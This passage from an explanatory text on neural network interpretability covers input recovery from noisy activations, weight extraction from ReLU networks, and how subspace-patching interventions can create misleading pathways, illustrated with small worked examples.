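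Onoo and colleagues also added noise to activations before the search. In the lower layers of VGG19, a convolutional image network, they could still recover an image that correlated above 0.9 with the original when the noisy activation's correlation with the clean one was only 0.3. At the same level of noise, they recovered text nearly perfectly from the lower layers of two transformers, BERT and OPT-350m. Recovery from GPT-2 was much worse, though still better than chance.

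Redundancy can explain this tolerance. Suppose a layer stores a number twice, so that $f(x) = (x, x)$. Noise moves the activation for 3 from (3, 3) to (4, 2), which no input can produce. The closest activation the network can produce is still (3, 3), so the search returns 3. If noise instead moves the activation to (4, 4), the search returns 4.

For decoder-only transformers, a researcher who has the activation at every position can search for the input text one token at a time. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to that position, so Nikolaou and colleagues could find the token that reproduced the first activation, fix it, and move on to the second. A text of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 then takes at most a million trials, whereas testing whole texts could take up to $50{,}000^{20}$.

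Input recovery shows that an activation preserves information about the input, but it does not identify a feature. A researcher who recovers a French sentence can see that it is French, but cannot tell from this whether the network represents that fact in a simple form or uses it.

Running a network can also reveal its layout, at least if it is a fully connected ReLU network. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered the depth, layer sizes and weights of a range of these networks by choosing inputs and studying the raw outputs.

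### When an intervention creates its own pathway

Access to the network makes interventions possible, but even a successful intervention can point to the wrong feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) demonstrates this with a network that has three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, the hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is $x$. The first neuron carries the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0, so the output depends only on the third.

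Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores its input along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the two idle neurons. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 3 and on 5, then replaces the first activation's component along that direction with the second's. This changes the first activation from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as it would if the direction held the input. The first neuron supplied the information about the input, and the swap carried it into the second neuron, which the network never uses.

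Replacing the full values of both idle neurons exposes the problem. Their values in the second run are 5 and 0, so the activation becomes (5, 0, 3) and the output stays at 3. Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small when the task was to name the recipient of a gift. Swapping along one direction shifted the model's relative probabilities for two names, but swapping the layer's whole activation had little effect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that, by this definition, even some sound explanations count as illusions.

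The risk is greatest when a method trains the direction to produce the expected change in output, as distributed alignment search does. Sutter and colleagues showed that sufficiently flexible maps can align any network with any algorithm, but in this example a single straight direction is enough. One check is to compare the swap with a swap of the surrounding neurons, as above. Another is to remove from the direction any neuron that has no effect on later layers. Removing the first neuron changes (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0), and swapping along this new direction does nothing because the second neuron is 0 in both runs. Both checks require the weights or the ability to run the network.
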